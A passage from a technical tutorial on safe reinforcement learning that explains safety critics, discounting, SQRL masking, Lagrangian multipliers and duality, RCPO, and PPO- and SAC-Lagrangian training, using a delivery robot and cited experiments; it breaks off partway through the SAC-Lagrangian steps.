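With γ = 0.9, the agent would accept an action that makes a fall inevitable 20 steps later. The same problem arises for the robot with two routes if the shortcut's failures happen 20 steps after the robot enters it. A perfectly trained critic with γ = 0.9 then estimates the shortcut's risk as 0.20 × 0.9^20 ≈ 0.024, below the limit of 0.05. With γ = 0.99, the estimate is 0.16.

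A discounted estimate also combines how likely a failure is with how soon it will come. An estimate of 0.12 could mean that a fall is certain in 20 steps or that there is a 13 per cent chance of falling at the next step. An agent can therefore lower its estimated risk by delaying a fall without making it less likely.

Critics that estimate the chance of success have the opposite error. Discounting makes distant successes look less likely, so the estimates are too cautious. *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which estimates the probability of reaching a goal without failing on the way, adds a compensation factor that reduces this error.

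Setting γ = 1 would remove the distortion but make the critic harder to train. For a robot that stands still and can never fall, the critic's Bellman equation would become Q = Q, which any number satisfies, so an early error of 0.6 could stay forever. With γ = 0.99, the equation is Q = 0.99 Q, and only 0 satisfies it.

A reasonable way to choose γ is to decide how many steps of warning the agent needs to avoid a failure. If an action is certain to lead to failure n steps later, γ must be at least ε^(1/n) for the action to be rejected at a threshold of ε. For 20 steps and a threshold of 0.2, the minimum γ is about 0.923. If the failure is not certain, γ must be higher or the threshold lower.

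### Whose future behaviour the critic assumes

An action's risk depends on what the agent does next. Suppose the robot has to drive to a junction before choosing between the shortcut and the detour, and the drive itself is harmless. Leaving the discount aside, the risk of driving to the junction could be any of these:

| Assumed behaviour after the junction | Estimated risk |
|---|---|
| The current policy, which always takes the shortcut | 0.20 |
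| A buffer with equal numbers of shortcut and detour trips | 0.11 |
| The current policy with risky actions such as the shortcut blocked | 0.02 |
| The safest possible continuation | 0.02 |

When a multiplier enforces a cost limit, the critic should predict the cost of following the current policy, because the limit applies to that policy's expected cost. A critic that predicted the cost of the safest continuation would underestimate the policy's cost, so the multiplier would end up too low.

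Srinivasan and colleagues warn against assuming that future actions come from the mixture of policies in the replay buffer. If the data include an early, reckless policy, a careful action can appear dangerous because reckless actions followed it. This problem arises when the critic's targets use the next action stored in the buffer. Sampling the next action a′ from the current policy avoids most of the problem, although the critic still has the most data on states that old policies visited.

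If a safety mechanism will override some of the policy's actions, the critic should account for the overrides. Thananjeyan and colleagues train a task policy and a recovery policy, which takes over when the critic's risk estimate is too high. They train the critic on the behaviour of the two policies together, since the task policy never acts alone.

In *Action Mapping for Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Environments with Constraints*, Theile, Dirnberger and colleagues (2024) assume that the agent acts as safely as possible after the current action. They call an action feasible if some policy could avoid every violation afterwards. The training target for such a critic must use the lowest predicted harm over all next actions, which is hard to compute when there are infinitely many. Zhang and colleagues train a second network, the backup actor, to find the action with the lowest predicted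 harm, and use that action as a′ in the target. Their critic estimates the worst future state instead of the total cost. Assuming the safest continuation leaves the agent as much freedom as possible, but the estimate is only right if something steers the agent to safety when it gets into trouble.

*SAC-Loco* (2025) trains its critic to predict whether a recovery policy can keep a simulated four-legged robot from falling. It records the last 150 steps before each fall and trains the recovery policy from these states. It then restarts the simulator in each state and runs the policy, and the critic learns from whether the robot recovers. The critic therefore learns what this recovery policy can do, which may be less than what is physically possible. The method also requires many restarts from just before a fall, which would be difficult with a real robot.

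The critic also needs data on the actions it must assess. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) points out that a critic trained only on a cautious safety policy's behaviour gets little data on the task actions it must later evaluate, such as dragging a bag along a table. Zhang and colleagues found that leaving out the cautious behaviour also reduces safety. When they stopped adding the backup actor's trajectories to the buffer, the share of safe episodes fell from 100 to 84 per cent in the moving-point example, with large differences between training runs, and from 100 to 98 per cent on a simulated driving task.

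### SQRL: practise failing first, then limit the risk

Many later methods build on Srinivasan and colleagues' Safety Q-functions for Reinforcement Learning (SQRL), which pre-trains while failures are tolerable and then fine-tunes on the target task.

In pre-training, the agent learns an easier version of the task with soft actor-critic, which encourages varied actions and so helps the agent find many ways to fail. At regular intervals, the algorithm runs a few episodes in which the safety critic restricts the policy, stores them in a small separate buffer and updates the safety critic on them. In these episodes, the algorithm favors actions whose estimated risk is just below the threshold, because they are the most informative about the boundary between safe and unsafe.

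The restriction, called masking, prevents the agent from taking any action whose estimated risk exceeds a threshold ε and scales up the probabilities of the remaining actions proportionally so that they sum to 1. Suppose the policy gives three actions probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, their estimated risks are 0.25, 0.08 and 0.02, and ε is 0.1. The mask removes the first action and raises the probabilities of the others to 0.6 and 0.4.

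A robot's motor commands are continuous, so the algorithm can't list them all. SQRL samples several commands from the policy, discards those whose estimated risk is above the threshold, and chooses among the rest, favouring those that are more probable under the policy. If none qualifies, it takes the one with the lowest estimated risk. Sampling works poorly when few commands qualify. If only 1 per cent of the policy's commands do, there is a 37 per cent chance that 100 samples will include none of them.

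Later methods try to avoid this search. Theile and colleagues train a network to generate only feasible actions, from which the policy chooses. Zhang and colleagues train a network to correct the policy's action. Replacing this correction network with a search over 1,025 sampled actions worked about as well on the moving-point task, but lowered the share of safe episodes on the driving task from 100 to 97 per cent. The search was 18 times slower on both tasks.

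In fine-tuning, SQRL keeps the mask and adds a penalty, so that apart from soft actor-critic's bonus for varied actions the policy maximises

reward − λ (Q(s, a) − ε).

SQRL adjusts the multiplier λ in the usual way, with the estimated risk in place of the cost and ε in place of the limit. The mask blocks risky actions immediately, while the penalty gradually trains the policy to stop proposing them.

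In principle, the critic evaluates the masked policy, but Srinivasan and colleagues compute its targets with actions from the unmasked policy. Early in training, the critic predicted that most actions would fail, so the mask also rejected most of the safe ones.

### What the guarantee requires

Srinivasan and colleagues prove that every policy during fine-tuning keeps its discounted failure probability below ε, given four assumptions. They say they don't make these assumptions in their experiments, and all four are likely to fail in practice.

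The proof assumes that the critic is exact for every state and action the agent has experienced, but no neural network trained on limited data is exact. The proof also applies to the masked policy, while SQRL trains the critic on targets for the unmasked policy.

It also assumes that any action that can immediately cause failure does so with probability above ε. This excludes rare accidents, such as a 2 per cent chance of slipping when ε is 0.1. Discounting makes the requirement stricter. With SQRL's usual settings of γ = 0.7 and ε = 0.1, an action with a 12 per cent chance of immediate failure has an estimated risk of 0.084 and passes the mask.

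The pre-training data must cover every state and action that comes up in fine-tuning. But fine-tuning is meant to teach the robot something new, such as running faster, which takes it into states it has not visited.

Finally, every non-failure state must have at least one action that leads to another non-failure state. This requirement fails for a robot that can tip too far to recover, because it will then fall whatever it does, even though it hasn't hit the ground yet.

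Even if all four assumptions held, the guarantee would be weaker than a limit on failures per episode. With γ = 0.7, a certain failure seven steps ahead has an estimated risk of only 0.08, so the mask allows the action. If the agent instead has a 4.7 per cent chance of failing at every step, its estimated risk is always just under 0.1. The mask then never blocks an action, but the agent fails in more than 99 per cent of 100-step episodes. A designer who wants at most 0.05 failures per episode therefore has to tune the threshold ε and can't simply set it to 0.05.

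### How SQRL performed

Srinivasan and colleagues tested SQRL in three simulated environments. In the navigation task, an agent with noisy movements can cross a narrow bridge between two lava pits or take a longer way round. The agent using SQRL fell into the lava in only about 1 per cent of cases while learning the target task.

A four-legged robot first learned to walk at 0.3 metres per second and then had to reach 0.4 during fine-tuning. In that second stage, it fell about 5 per cent of the time with SQRL and about three times as often with ordinary soft actor-critic, which had the same pre-training but no safety critic. SQRL also learned faster and more steadily, probably because a fall ends the episode and cuts off the reward.

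The third task was to rotate a cube with a five-fingered robot hand. SQRL dropped the cube less often than any other method, but ordinary soft actor-critic rotated it better. Srinivasan and colleagues acknowledge that the safety policy can be overly cautious here. The target task required larger rotations than pre-training did, so the critic may have overestimated the risk of unfamiliar movements.

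They also tested whether the threshold ε controls how much risk the agent takes. In the navigation task, with extra noise, the agent consistently went around the lava when ε was 0.05 and between the pits when it was 0.2, over several trials. The test compared routes, not failure rates, so it doesn't show that the agent failed less than 5 or 20 per cent of the time. The threshold also changes how far ahead the mask works. With the navigation task's usual γ of 0.65, the mask blocks actions certain to lead to failure up to six steps ahead when ε is 0.05, but only up to three steps ahead when it is 0.2.

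These failure rates exclude failures during pre-training, which took 50,000 steps for navigation, 500,000 for walking and a million for the cube. That is acceptable in simulation, but it would be a serious problem for a robot that had to learn by physically falling. Thananjeyan and colleagues reduce this problem by first training the critic on a stored set of violations, which people can collect under controlled conditions.

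### Better targets and more failures to learn from

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *λ-Reachability*, try to make critics learn about distant failures faster. They argue that one-step targets pass information back only one step per update and also pass on the critic's early errors. Their targets use the safety signals recorded over the next n steps and, with a probability that shrinks as n grows, the critic's own estimate at the end of those steps. They choose n at random, with an average of about 100 in their main setting. The critic, which also predicts the worst future state, was more accurate than one trained on one-step targets, both in simulation and on real humanoid robots.

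Ju and colleagues label each recorded state by whether the robot stayed up for the next H steps, and train the critic mainly as a classifier of these labels. Its output can be read as the probability of staying up for that long. Unlike a one-step classifier's labels, these cover a stretch of future behaviour. On a simulated four-legged robot, an H of 25 steps, or half a second, worked best. At 50 steps, the critic was harder to train and became too cautious on terrain and under pushes that differed from those in training.

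If the time limit stops a recorded episode while the robot is stumbling, the recording doesn't show whether the robot would have fallen, so the last steps can't be labeled with certainty. *Arrive and Survive* (2026), which learns from a failure flag, counts such cases as survived. Chen and colleagues also assume that a robot that is safe at the end of an episode stays safe, and acknowledge that this can bias the labels. A critic with one-step targets can avoid the problem by using its estimate for the next state at a time limit and treating only real failures as terminal.

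Failures also become rarer as the policy improves, so new data gradually replace the old failures in the buffer and the critic can forget them. Ju and colleagues keep safe and unsafe transitions in separate buffers and draw a fixed share of each batch from each. This keeps failures in the training data, but the critic's output no longer matches the true probability of failure. Suppose 1 per cent of transitions lead to a failure but half of those in each batch do. The odds of failure in training are then 99 times too high, and an action with a true risk of 1 per cent gets an estimate of 50 per cent. The designer has to correct the estimated odds or choose the threshold using data with the natural failure rate.

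Zhang and Guo add a term to the loss that penalises large predictions, because they worry about overestimation. With a weight w on this term, the best prediction is the target divided by 1 + w. The estimate at each step is used to compute the one before it, so the reduction compounds over time, much as it would with a lower discount factor. Lowering the estimates is questionable where missing a danger is worse than a false alarm, so other researchers deliberately train pessimistic critics.

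Comparing several critics can reveal uncertainty, but when the safety signal is a flag that is rarely raised, their agreement is little reason to trust their estimates. *COP-Q* (2026) found that such a signal made its critics' estimates much more alike. The method, which relies on differences between the critics, then lost its safety advantage over a simpler one, and training became unstable on two simulated robots.

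### Checking a critic when failures are rare

A critic is well calibrated if about 10 per cent of the actions with an estimated risk of 0.1 lead to a failure, and likewise for other risk levels. To check this, one can run the policy that the critic assumes, group the actions by estimated risk, and compare each group's average estimate with the fraction that led to a failure. For a discounted critic, that fraction is replaced by the group's average outcome, where an action's outcome is γⁿ if a failure came n steps later and 0 if none came. A thousand steps that lead to one crash provide only one example of a failure, so the number of failed episodes matters much more than the number of steps.

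Since most actions are safe, it also helps to evaluate the critic on safe and unsafe actions separately. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) reports how many unsafe steps its critic accepted and how many safe steps it rejected. The critic accepted a non-negligible share of the unsafe steps. The paper notes that the critic isn't the only possible cause, because whether a step counts as unsafe also depends on what the policy did afterwards.

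A warning must also come early enough. Chen and colleagues measure this by dividing the time between the first warning and the failure by the total time before the failure. If a robot falls at step 100 and the critic first warns at step 80, the score is 0.2. A critic that always predicted danger would score 1, so this measure is only useful together with the rate of false alarms.

If the estimates are poorly calibrated, the designer can choose a threshold from observed failures. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) does this for a robot that pours rice. It collects trajectories that ended in a spill and sets the threshold so that only about 12 per cent of them have an estimated risk below it. The threshold was 0.02 for a controller that relied on colour images and 0.24 for one with additional kinds of sensor data. In tests, both let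 through close to 12 per cent of spills, so the same estimate meant different things for the two controllers.

This procedure needs at least 8 failed trajectories for a target of 12 per cent and 99 for a target of 1 per cent. It also assumes that new trajectories resemble the old ones, which stops being true once the policy changes. *SEVI* (2026) set its thresholds once, using 50 successful and 50 failed trials, before training continued on three manipulation tasks. Raising or lowering them by 20 per cent changed the success rate by less than 9 per cent. This suggests that success doesn't depend heavily on the exact thresholds, but the robot could do harm more or less often even if the success rate stayed similar.

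The finished policy needs its own test. *Certified Safety Curation* (2026) evaluates a policy over 100 episodes and computes an exact upper limit on the probability that an episode exceeds its cost budget. For two failures in 100 trips on the detour, the same calculation gives an upper limit of 0.052 at 90 per cent confidence, slightly above the permitted 0.05.

Even a critic that predicts failures well may not prevent them. In *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed* (2025), an agent balances a pole on a cart and hands control to a safety policy when its critics predict danger. With one pair of switching thresholds, every failure happened after the safety policy had taken over, because the switch came too late. In a typical case, the critics disagreed strongly just before the failure, which suggests that the safety policy had little training in those states. *Accurate Failure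 Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026) makes a similar point about language-model agents. It tested a critic that responded to predicted failures by either undoing the agent's last action or adding a message warning that failure was likely.

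## Turning the cost limit into a learned penalty

A fixed penalty made the robot with two routes either too reckless or too cautious, and the right penalty size depended on the rewards. Lagrangian methods learn the size during training, using the cost limit d. The derivation below assumes that the learner can measure a policy's expected cost J_C(π) accurately.

### From a limit to a multiplier

The Lagrangian of the problem is

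L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ (J_C(π) − d), with λ ≥ 0.

This is the expected return minus λ for every unit of cost above the limit. A policy whose cost is below the limit gets a bonus of λ for every unit below it. If there are several costs, each has its own limit, multiplier and term.

Suppose the learner chooses a policy and an opponent then chooses λ to make L as small as possible. If the policy exceeds the limit, the opponent can push L as low as he likes by raising λ. If the policy is within the limit, he can do no better than λ = 0, which leaves J_R(π). To get the highest L, the learner must therefore choose the feasible policy with the highest return, so the constrained problem is the same as

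max over π of min over λ ≥ 0 of L(π, λ).

Swapping the order gives the dual problem,

min over λ ≥ 0 of max over π of L(π, λ).

Now λ is fixed when the learner chooses its policy, and the term λd is the same for every policy, so the inner problem is ordinary reinforcement learning with a reward of r − λc at each step. D(λ) denotes the highest L that any policy reaches at a given λ. It is an upper bound on the return of any feasible policy, because every feasible policy is one of the candidates and its bonus is never negative. The dual problem is to find the lowest such bound over all λ.

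For the robot with d = 0.05, the shortcut has L = 10 − λ(0.20 − 0.05) and the detour has L = 6 − λ(0.02 − 0.05):

| λ | Shortcut: 10 − 0.15λ | Detour: 6 + 0.03λ | D(λ) | Better route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.00 | 6.00 | 10.00 | Shortcut |
| 10 | 8.50 | 6.30 | 8.50 | Shortcut |
| 22.2 | 6.67 | 6.67 | 6.67 | Tie |
| 30 | 5.50 | 6.90 | 6.90 | Detour |

D is lowest where the two lines cross, at λ* = 4/0.18 ≈ 22.2, and its value there is 6.67. The best mixture within the limit, taking the shortcut on one trip in six, earns the same 6.67.

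The learner can find λ* without drawing these lines. The slope of D at λ is d − J_C(π), where π is the best policy for that λ, so a small step downhill is

λ ← max(0, λ + η (J_C(π) − d)),

where η is the step size. The usual name for this rule is dual ascent, which comes from problems that minimise a cost and therefore climb the dual function. The rule needs only the policy's measured cost, with no formula for the cost and no model of the environment. D is also convex, because it is the maximum of straight lines in λ, so the multiplier can't get stuck in a local minimum. The search for the best policy at each λ has no such protection.

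### The multiplier as an exchange rate

At the optimum, λ* is the reward the agent gives up for each unit of cost it avoids. Moving one trip in a hundred from the shortcut to the detour lowers the robot's average reward by 0.04 and its failure rate by 0.0018, so λ* is 22.2 units of reward per failure avoided. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) uses the economists' term "shadow price" for the rate at which the best value improves as the constraint loosens. If the company raises the limit from 0.05 to 0.06, the best reward rises by 0.01 × 22.2, from 6.67 to 6.89.

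That rate holds up to a limit of 0.20. Above 0.20, the robot can always take the shortcut, so λ* is 0. Below 0.02, no policy is feasible, so dual ascent raises λ forever. A multiplier that keeps rising may therefore mean that no policy can meet the limit.

λ* reflects how much reward the agent gives up for safety, not how bad a failure is. If the detour earned 9 instead of 6, the agent would give up less reward by taking it, and λ* would drop to 5.6. Doubling every reward doubles λ* to 44.4 and leaves the best policy unchanged. The designer doesn't have to choose a new penalty, because the multiplier is learned, but with the same step size it needs about twice as many updates to reach the new λ*.

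### Why the two problems have the same value

The robot's two answers agreed at 6.67. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proves that they agree in general under fairly mild conditions. Rewards and costs must be bounded and share a discount factor, and at least one policy must stay strictly below the limit (Slater's condition). The detour satisfies Slater's condition with 0.03 to spare. The policy must also be free to randomise in any way. If the operator allows only fixed routes, the best feasible reward is 6, but the lowest value of D is still 6.67, a gap of 0.67.

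The result is surprising because averaging the action probabilities of two policies doesn't generally average their returns. Suppose a robot earns 10 for passing through two gates in a row. Policy A passes through both and earns 10, while policy B stops at any gate it reaches and earns 0, so their average return is 5. A robot that averages their action probabilities passes each gate with probability 0.5, so its expected return is only 10 × 0.25 = 2.5.

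Averaging the policies' occupancy measures solves the problem. A policy's occupancy measure is how often it visits each state and takes each action there, discounted over time. Half of the averaged episodes reach the second gate, and the robot goes through it in all of them because only policy A gets that far. The policy that matches the averaged measure passes the first gate with probability 0.5 and the second with probability 1, and it earns 5.

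The proof relies on the fact that any average of two occupancy measures belongs to some policy. Return and cost are both sums over the occupancy measure, so that policy has exactly the average return and the average cost. The curve of best achievable return against the cost limit therefore can't dip below a straight line between two of its points, because some policy achieves the return and cost at each point on the line. This means the curve has a tangent line at d that never passes below it. The slope of the tangent is λ*, and its height at d is the lowest value of D, which therefore equals the best feasible return.

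A neural network can't represent every policy, so some gap may return. Paternain and colleagues suppose that the network can imitate any policy closely enough that, in each state, the differences in action probabilities add up to at most ε. The loss is then at most

(B₀ + λB) ε / (1 − γ),

where B₀ and B bound the reward and the cost of one step and λ is the optimal multiplier for a slightly stricter limit. The bound shrinks to zero with ε, but it can be loose. With B₀ = B = 1, a multiplier of 22 and ε = 0.01, it allows a loss of 23 per cent of the largest possible return. If no policy meets the stricter limit, the multiplier is infinite and the bound is empty.

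They also concede that most networks in use aren't this flexible. The network usually outputs the mean, and sometimes the variance, of a distribution. If the shortcut and the detour start on opposite sides of a wall, a robot that draws its steering angle from a bell curve can't go left one time in six and right otherwise without sometimes driving at the wall.

Their experiment uses a grid with an unsafe bridge on the short path and a safe bridge on a longer one. The agent must avoid the unsafe bridge with 99 per cent probability. The gap effectively vanished when an exact algorithm found the best path for each multiplier, and closed more slowly with a single policy-gradient step per update. The approximation error mattered even on this small grid. When the researchers forced the policy to treat groups of neighbouring squares alike, the gap grew with group size, and with the largest groups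 the agent never learned the task.

### Limits that must hold under uncertain dynamics

In the theorem, the learner need not know how the environment behaves, as long as that behaviour is fixed. A designer who trains in simulation may want a policy that meets the limit in every environment within some range, because motors age and floors get wet. In this robust version of the problem, each policy is judged by its worst-case return and its worst-case cost. The worst environment differs from policy to policy. *Efficient Policy Optimization in Robust Constrained MDPs with Iteration Complexity Guarantees* (2025) explains that an average of occupancy measures may then not be the occupancy measure of any policy.

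Ma, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality*, construct a case with a duality gap. The agent earns a reward of 1 for each step in state A but must also visit state B often enough. In A, one action keeps the agent there and the other moves it to B with a probability between 0.25 and 0.75. From B it always returns to A. The worst case for the reward is a probability of 0.75, because the agent then spends the most time in B, while the worst case for the visit requirement is 0.25.

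The paper's numerical illustration requires 1 discounted visit to B, but no policy can guarantee more than 2/9. With a requirement of 1/9 and the same discount factor of 0.5, the paper's formulas give a best return of 1.70 and a dual value of 1.727.

The gap of 0.027 is small, and it depends on which policies are allowed. An agent could toss a coin at the start of each episode to decide whether to use the second action always or never. It would meet the requirement and earn 1.727, but it would have to remember the toss, which an ordinary policy can't do. Ma and colleagues mention that another team proved a zero gap for a different set of policies. They also point out that a Lagrangian method may still find the best policy when there is a gap. But *Near-Optimal Policy Identification in Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Epigraph Form* (2024) warns that even with a zero gap and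 the right multiplier, conflicting gradients can make the best robust policy hard to find.

### The right multiplier may not lead to the right policy

When the duality gap is zero, the dual problem gives the right value, but it may not give the robot a policy that meets the cost limit. At λ* = 22.2, the two routes and all their mixtures have the same L, so an algorithm that maximises L may return the shortcut, which exceeds the limit.

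*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) shows that this can happen whenever the best constrained policy has to randomise. That policy maximises L at λ*, but so does at least one policy that doesn't randomise, and that second policy may violate the constraint.

In their example, an agent monitors two regions. It must spend at least a third of its time in each and as much of the rest as possible at a base between them. From the base it must move to one of the regions, and from a region it can stay or return to the base. The agent solves the task if it chooses between its two options with equal probability at every step. Suppose the requirements are replaced with a reward of λ₁ for each step in region 1, λ₂ for each step in region 2 and 1 for each step at the base. If both multipliers are below 1, the agent returns to the base every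 second step, which leaves too little time for the regions. If one multiplier is above 1 and larger than the other, the agent stays in that region forever. If both equal 1, every policy earns the same reward. No choice of multipliers therefore makes the correct policy the only optimal one.

Dual ascent has the same difficulty. Suppose the delivery robot starts at λ = 0 with a step size of 10, measures its costs exactly and always takes the better route for the current λ. An update on the shortcut raises λ by 10 × 0.15 = 1.5, and an update on the detour lowers it by 0.3. After 15 updates on the shortcut, λ is 22.5. One update on the detour then lowers it to 22.2, just below λ*, and from there the robot repeats a pattern of one shortcut and five detours. Over each cycle it averages 0.05 failures and a reward of 6.67, as it should. But when training stops, the resulting robot always takes the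 shortcut or always takes the detour.

### Keeping the multiplier running after training

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues accept that the policy may never settle and make its switching between behaviours part of the solution. Their policy takes the multiplier λ as an input along with the state. During training, the algorithm draws many values of λ and trains the policy to maximise r − λ(c − d) for each one, without dual ascent. After training, the agent keeps updating λ from the costs it incurs, and the policy's behaviour changes accordingly.

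The multiplier then keeps a running total of how far the agent has been over or under its limit. If the delivery robot updates λ after every trip with a step size of 10, a failure adds 9.5 and a safe trip subtracts 0.5. After a failure on the shortcut, the robot takes the detour for up to 19 trips, or longer if it fails again, and then returns to the shortcut. Since λ can't go below zero, a long run of safe trips allows only limited extra risk later.

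If a strictly feasible policy exists, costs are bounded and the measured costs are unbiased, the long-run average cost meets the limit with probability 1. The average reward differs from the best by at most an amount proportional to the step size. This guarantee applies to a single endless run, which makes it stronger than one about the average over many runs. It still allows stretches of high risk, and each customer whose package takes the shortcut faces a failure probability of 0.20.

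The theorem also assumes that the policy is the true maximiser for every λ, but a trained network only approximates it. *Saute RL* (2022) objects that it's unclear whether the algorithm trains a policy that meets the constraint with probability 1. In practice, a bigger obstacle may be that the agent needs a cost signal for as long as it operates. A bumper switch can supply one indefinitely, but if people have to judge the harm, they must keep labelling after deployment.

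In the main experiment, an agent on a 10 × 10 field had to spend at least 20, 15, 10 and 5 per cent of its time in four regions. All 100 runs of 200,000 steps met all four requirements. There was no other reward to earn, so the experiment shows that the method can meet several limits at once but not how much reward it gives up to do so.

In the two-region example, an ordinary method that adjusts the policy and the multiplier together was slow to respond. The multiplier crossed its critical value after about 382,000 rounds, but the policy changed only at about 390,000 because the agent had to relearn what to do. During that delay, the agent fell further behind its requirement. A policy that takes the multiplier as an input has already learned both behaviours, so it switches immediately.

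### Recovering a single policy

Many guarantees for Lagrangian methods apply to the mixture of all policies produced during training. Using the mixture requires storing every policy and drawing one at random. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, object that this takes a lot of memory and that the cost limit holds only on average over the draw. If a company drew one policy from the delivery robot's repeating pattern and kept it, there would be a one-in-six chance that the robot would always take the shortcut.

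Lu and colleagues add a small bonus for randomness, equal to τ times the policy's entropy, so that each λ has exactly one best policy. For the delivery robot with τ = 0.1, the best policy takes the shortcut one time in six when λ is about 23.1. The best policy is very sensitive to λ near that value. At λ = 22.2 it takes the shortcut half the time and fails in 11 per cent of episodes, so a 4 per cent error in λ more than doubles the failure rate. A larger τ reduces this sensitivity but moves the problem further from the original one.

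The sensitivity is one reason a guarantee for the final policy takes so much computation. If the algorithm makes one policy update per multiplier update after a careful start, the work grows as 1/ε^3.5, where ε is the permitted error in both reward and constraint. Halving the error then takes about 11 times as much work. Solving each inner problem accurately before changing λ reduces that factor to about 4. *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (2023) had already proved that the final policy converges for two algorithms, one with this kind of regularisation and one that anticipates the next gradient. The proofs by Lu and colleagues cover policies stored as tables or built from fixed features, so they don't extend to deep networks.

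### Reward Constrained Policy Optimization

*Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (RCPO; Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor, 2018) adds the multiplier λ to an actor-critic method. At each step the agent receives a reward r and a cost c, and the algorithm computes the penalised reward r − λc. A single critic learns the value of this penalised reward, and the policy learns from the critic. After the episode, the algorithm raises λ if the measured cost was above the limit and lowers it if the cost was below, by an amount that depends on the size of the gap.

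The critic learns fastest, then the policy, then the multiplier, as in Borkar's method. The policy and the multiplier are therefore almost constant while the critic learns. In the proof, the multiplier's step size becomes negligible compared with the policy's.

The critic and the multiplier also use different versions of the cost. The critic needs a discounted sum of costs over time, but the limit may apply to something else, such as an average or the probability of a crash. RCPO therefore guides the policy with the discounted cost and updates λ with the cost that the limit applies to. If the critic underestimates the shortcut's risk, the observed failures still raise λ.

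Tessler and colleagues prove that RCPO converges with probability 1 to a fixed point that meets the limit. They assume that every local minimum of the discounted cost is a feasible policy, so an agent that only tried to reduce cost would always end up within the limit. This assumption is reasonable for a limit on motor torque, since a robot can always apply none, but it fails if a robot can get stuck with a dangerous gait that any small change would make more dangerous. The fixed point also need not be the best feasible policy, so the result would still hold for a delivery robot that always took the detour.

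The proof also requires step sizes that shrink towards zero. In the robot experiments, the multiplier's step size was practically constant. It was multiplied by 1 − 10⁻⁹ at each update, so it fell by at most 0.1 per cent over a run of a million steps.

One experiment used a grid in which a Mars rover can take a shorter path with more rocks. With limits of 1 and 50 per cent on the probability of a crash, RCPO learned faster and more steadily than a Lagrangian method without the discounted critic. The other experiments used six simulated robots that had to keep their average torque below 25 per cent. Tessler and colleagues compared RCPO with fixed penalties of 0, 0.00001, 0.1 and 100. Each cell below gives torque in per cent, then reward:

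| Robot | No penalty | Best fixed penalty above 0 within the limit | RCPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 30.4 / 94 | 2.4 / 12 | 24.0 / 73 |
| Walker2d | 24.6 / 3,364 | 13.6 / 824 | 25.2 / 592 |
| Hopper | 31.5 / 2,611 | 15.7 / 866 | 26.0 / 1,139 |
| Humanoid | 28.6 / 617 | None | 24.3 / 606 |
| HalfCheetah | 37.8 / 2,990 | 13.9 / −0.4 | 26.7 / 1,547 |
| Ant | 36.7 / 1,313 | 16.6 / 1,012 | 15.2 / 1,032 |

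RCPO used the permitted torque much better than the fixed penalties on Swimmer and HalfCheetah, but it ended slightly above the limit on three of the six robots. On Walker2d, training without any penalty already met the limit, so the right multiplier was 0, but RCPO lost over 80 per cent of the reward. The fixed penalties are also a weak baseline, because none were tested between 0.00001 and 0.1. On HalfCheetah, torque fell from 40.8 to 13.9 per cent between those two values, and a designer who tried a few more would probably have found a better one.

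Tessler and colleagues suggest that large fixed penalties failed because they outweighed the reward early in training, when the robot could barely move and earned little. The agent then learned to save torque and never discovered how much it could earn by running. They call this explanation plausible but did not test it separately.

The HalfCheetah result does suggest that training somehow got stuck. If torque is measured as a fraction of its maximum, a penalty of 0.1 subtracts at most 100 points over the usual 1,000 steps. The policy trained without a penalty would still have scored about 2,900 under it, while the policy trained with the penalty scored −0.4. Better policies clearly existed, but training didn't find them. Testing whether the early penalty was responsible would require introducing the same penalty later in training and comparing the results.

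In the robot tasks, RCPO started with λ = 0 and raised it slowly, so the robot could learn to move before the penalty became large. Early policies therefore receive almost no penalty for the harm they do. This hardly matters when the harm is simulated motor wear, but a robot learning in a real warehouse would have most of its crashes during this period.

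## Building the penalty into standard learning algorithms

RCPO trains a single critic on the penalised reward. Later methods usually keep reward and cost separate until the policy update, and add the multiplier to an algorithm that already works well without constraints. The two main choices are proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which Spoor and colleagues describe as the most widely used, and soft actor-critic (SAC). This requires only a small change to the code. In OmniSafe, an open-source library of safe reinforcement learning algorithms, Lagrangian PPO is the ordinary PPO class plus a separate object that handles λ.

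### PPO-Lagrangian

PPO runs the current policy for a while and computes an advantage for each action the agent took. The advantage is how much better things went after the action than they usually go from that state, as estimated by the critic. PPO then makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. It keeps each update small by clipping, which means it stops pushing an action's probability further once it has changed by a set fraction, often 20 per cent.

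A cost advantage works the same way. It is positive if more harm followed the action than usually follows from that state. One round of PPO-Lagrangian then looks like this:

1. Run the current policy for a fixed number of steps and record the states, actions, rewards and costs. Spoor and colleagues use 20,000 steps, or 20 episodes of 1,000.
2. Average the total cost of these episodes and update the multiplier: λ ← max(0, λ + η (average cost − d)).
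3. Compute a reward advantage A_R and a cost advantage A_C for every recorded step, each with its own critic.
4. Combine them into one penalised advantage, A = (A_R − λA_C) / (1 + λ).
5. Update the policy with PPO's clipped objective, in several passes over the data.
6. Fit the reward critic to the observed returns and the cost critic to the observed future costs.
7. Throw the data away and start again.

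OmniSafe's *Lagrangian Methods* puts step 2 after the policy updates in its description but before them in its list of function calls. The order only affects whether the policy learns with the new λ or the previous round's λ, which makes little difference if λ changes slowly.

Suppose an action has a reward advantage of 2 and a cost advantage of 0.5, so it earns more reward and does more harm than usual. At λ = 3, the penalised advantage is (2 − 1.5)/4 = 0.125, and PPO makes the action more likely. At λ = 6, with the same critic estimates, it is (2 − 3)/7 ≈ −0.14, and PPO makes the action less likely. The switch comes at λ = 4, where the penalty equals the reward advantage.

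### SAC-Lagrangian

SAC updates its networks continually from a replay buffer, and one round takes a single step in the environment:

1. Take one action with the current policy and store the state, action, reward, cost and next state in the buffer.
2. Draw a random batch from the buffer.
3. Update the reward critic Q and the safety critic Q_C on this batch, sampling the next action in each target from the current policy.
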